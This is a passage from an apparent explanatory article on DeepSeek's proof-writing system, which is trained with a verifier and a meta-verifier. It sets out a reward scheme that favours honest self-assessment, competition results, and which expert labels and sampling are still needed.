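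5. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to check. DeepSeek had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any problems it reported. Clear cases became new training data for the verifier.

In step 4, the writer gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5. If the writer also gives it 0.5 and explains the flaw well, its reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If the writer gives it 1, the reward is at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. Writing a better proof brings a higher reward than either, which encourages the writer to look for flaws and repair them before it finishes.

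The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so a test of scores alone would have shown no improvement. But the meta-verifier also supplied part of the training reward, so its ratings are weaker evidence than new expert ratings would be.

DeepSeek reports that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a great deal of computation to write, check and revise many proofs. These results are good evidence that a trained verifier can help a model write better proofs. They don't measure the verifier's error rate on a single proof, because the system could keep only the proofs that passed repeated checks.

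### Which human labels are still needed

DeepSeek used no new human labels in the last two rounds of training, but the automatic labels came from models that had learned from experts. To start the process, experts had to grade proofs and rate the verifier's criticisms. Grades alone can't teach a verifier to tell a real flaw from an invented one when both lead to the same score. In the study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, written human critiques served the same purpose for more open-ended tasks.

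People also need to grade a new random sample whenever the field, the type of problem or the model writing the proofs changes. The sample should include proofs that every judge accepted, in case the judges share a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 7% of flawed proofs, measuring that rate to within about 3 percentage points takes roughly 280 proofs that experts have found to be flawed. A second expert needs to grade at least some of these proofs, since the first expert's mistakes could otherwise be counted as the judge's.
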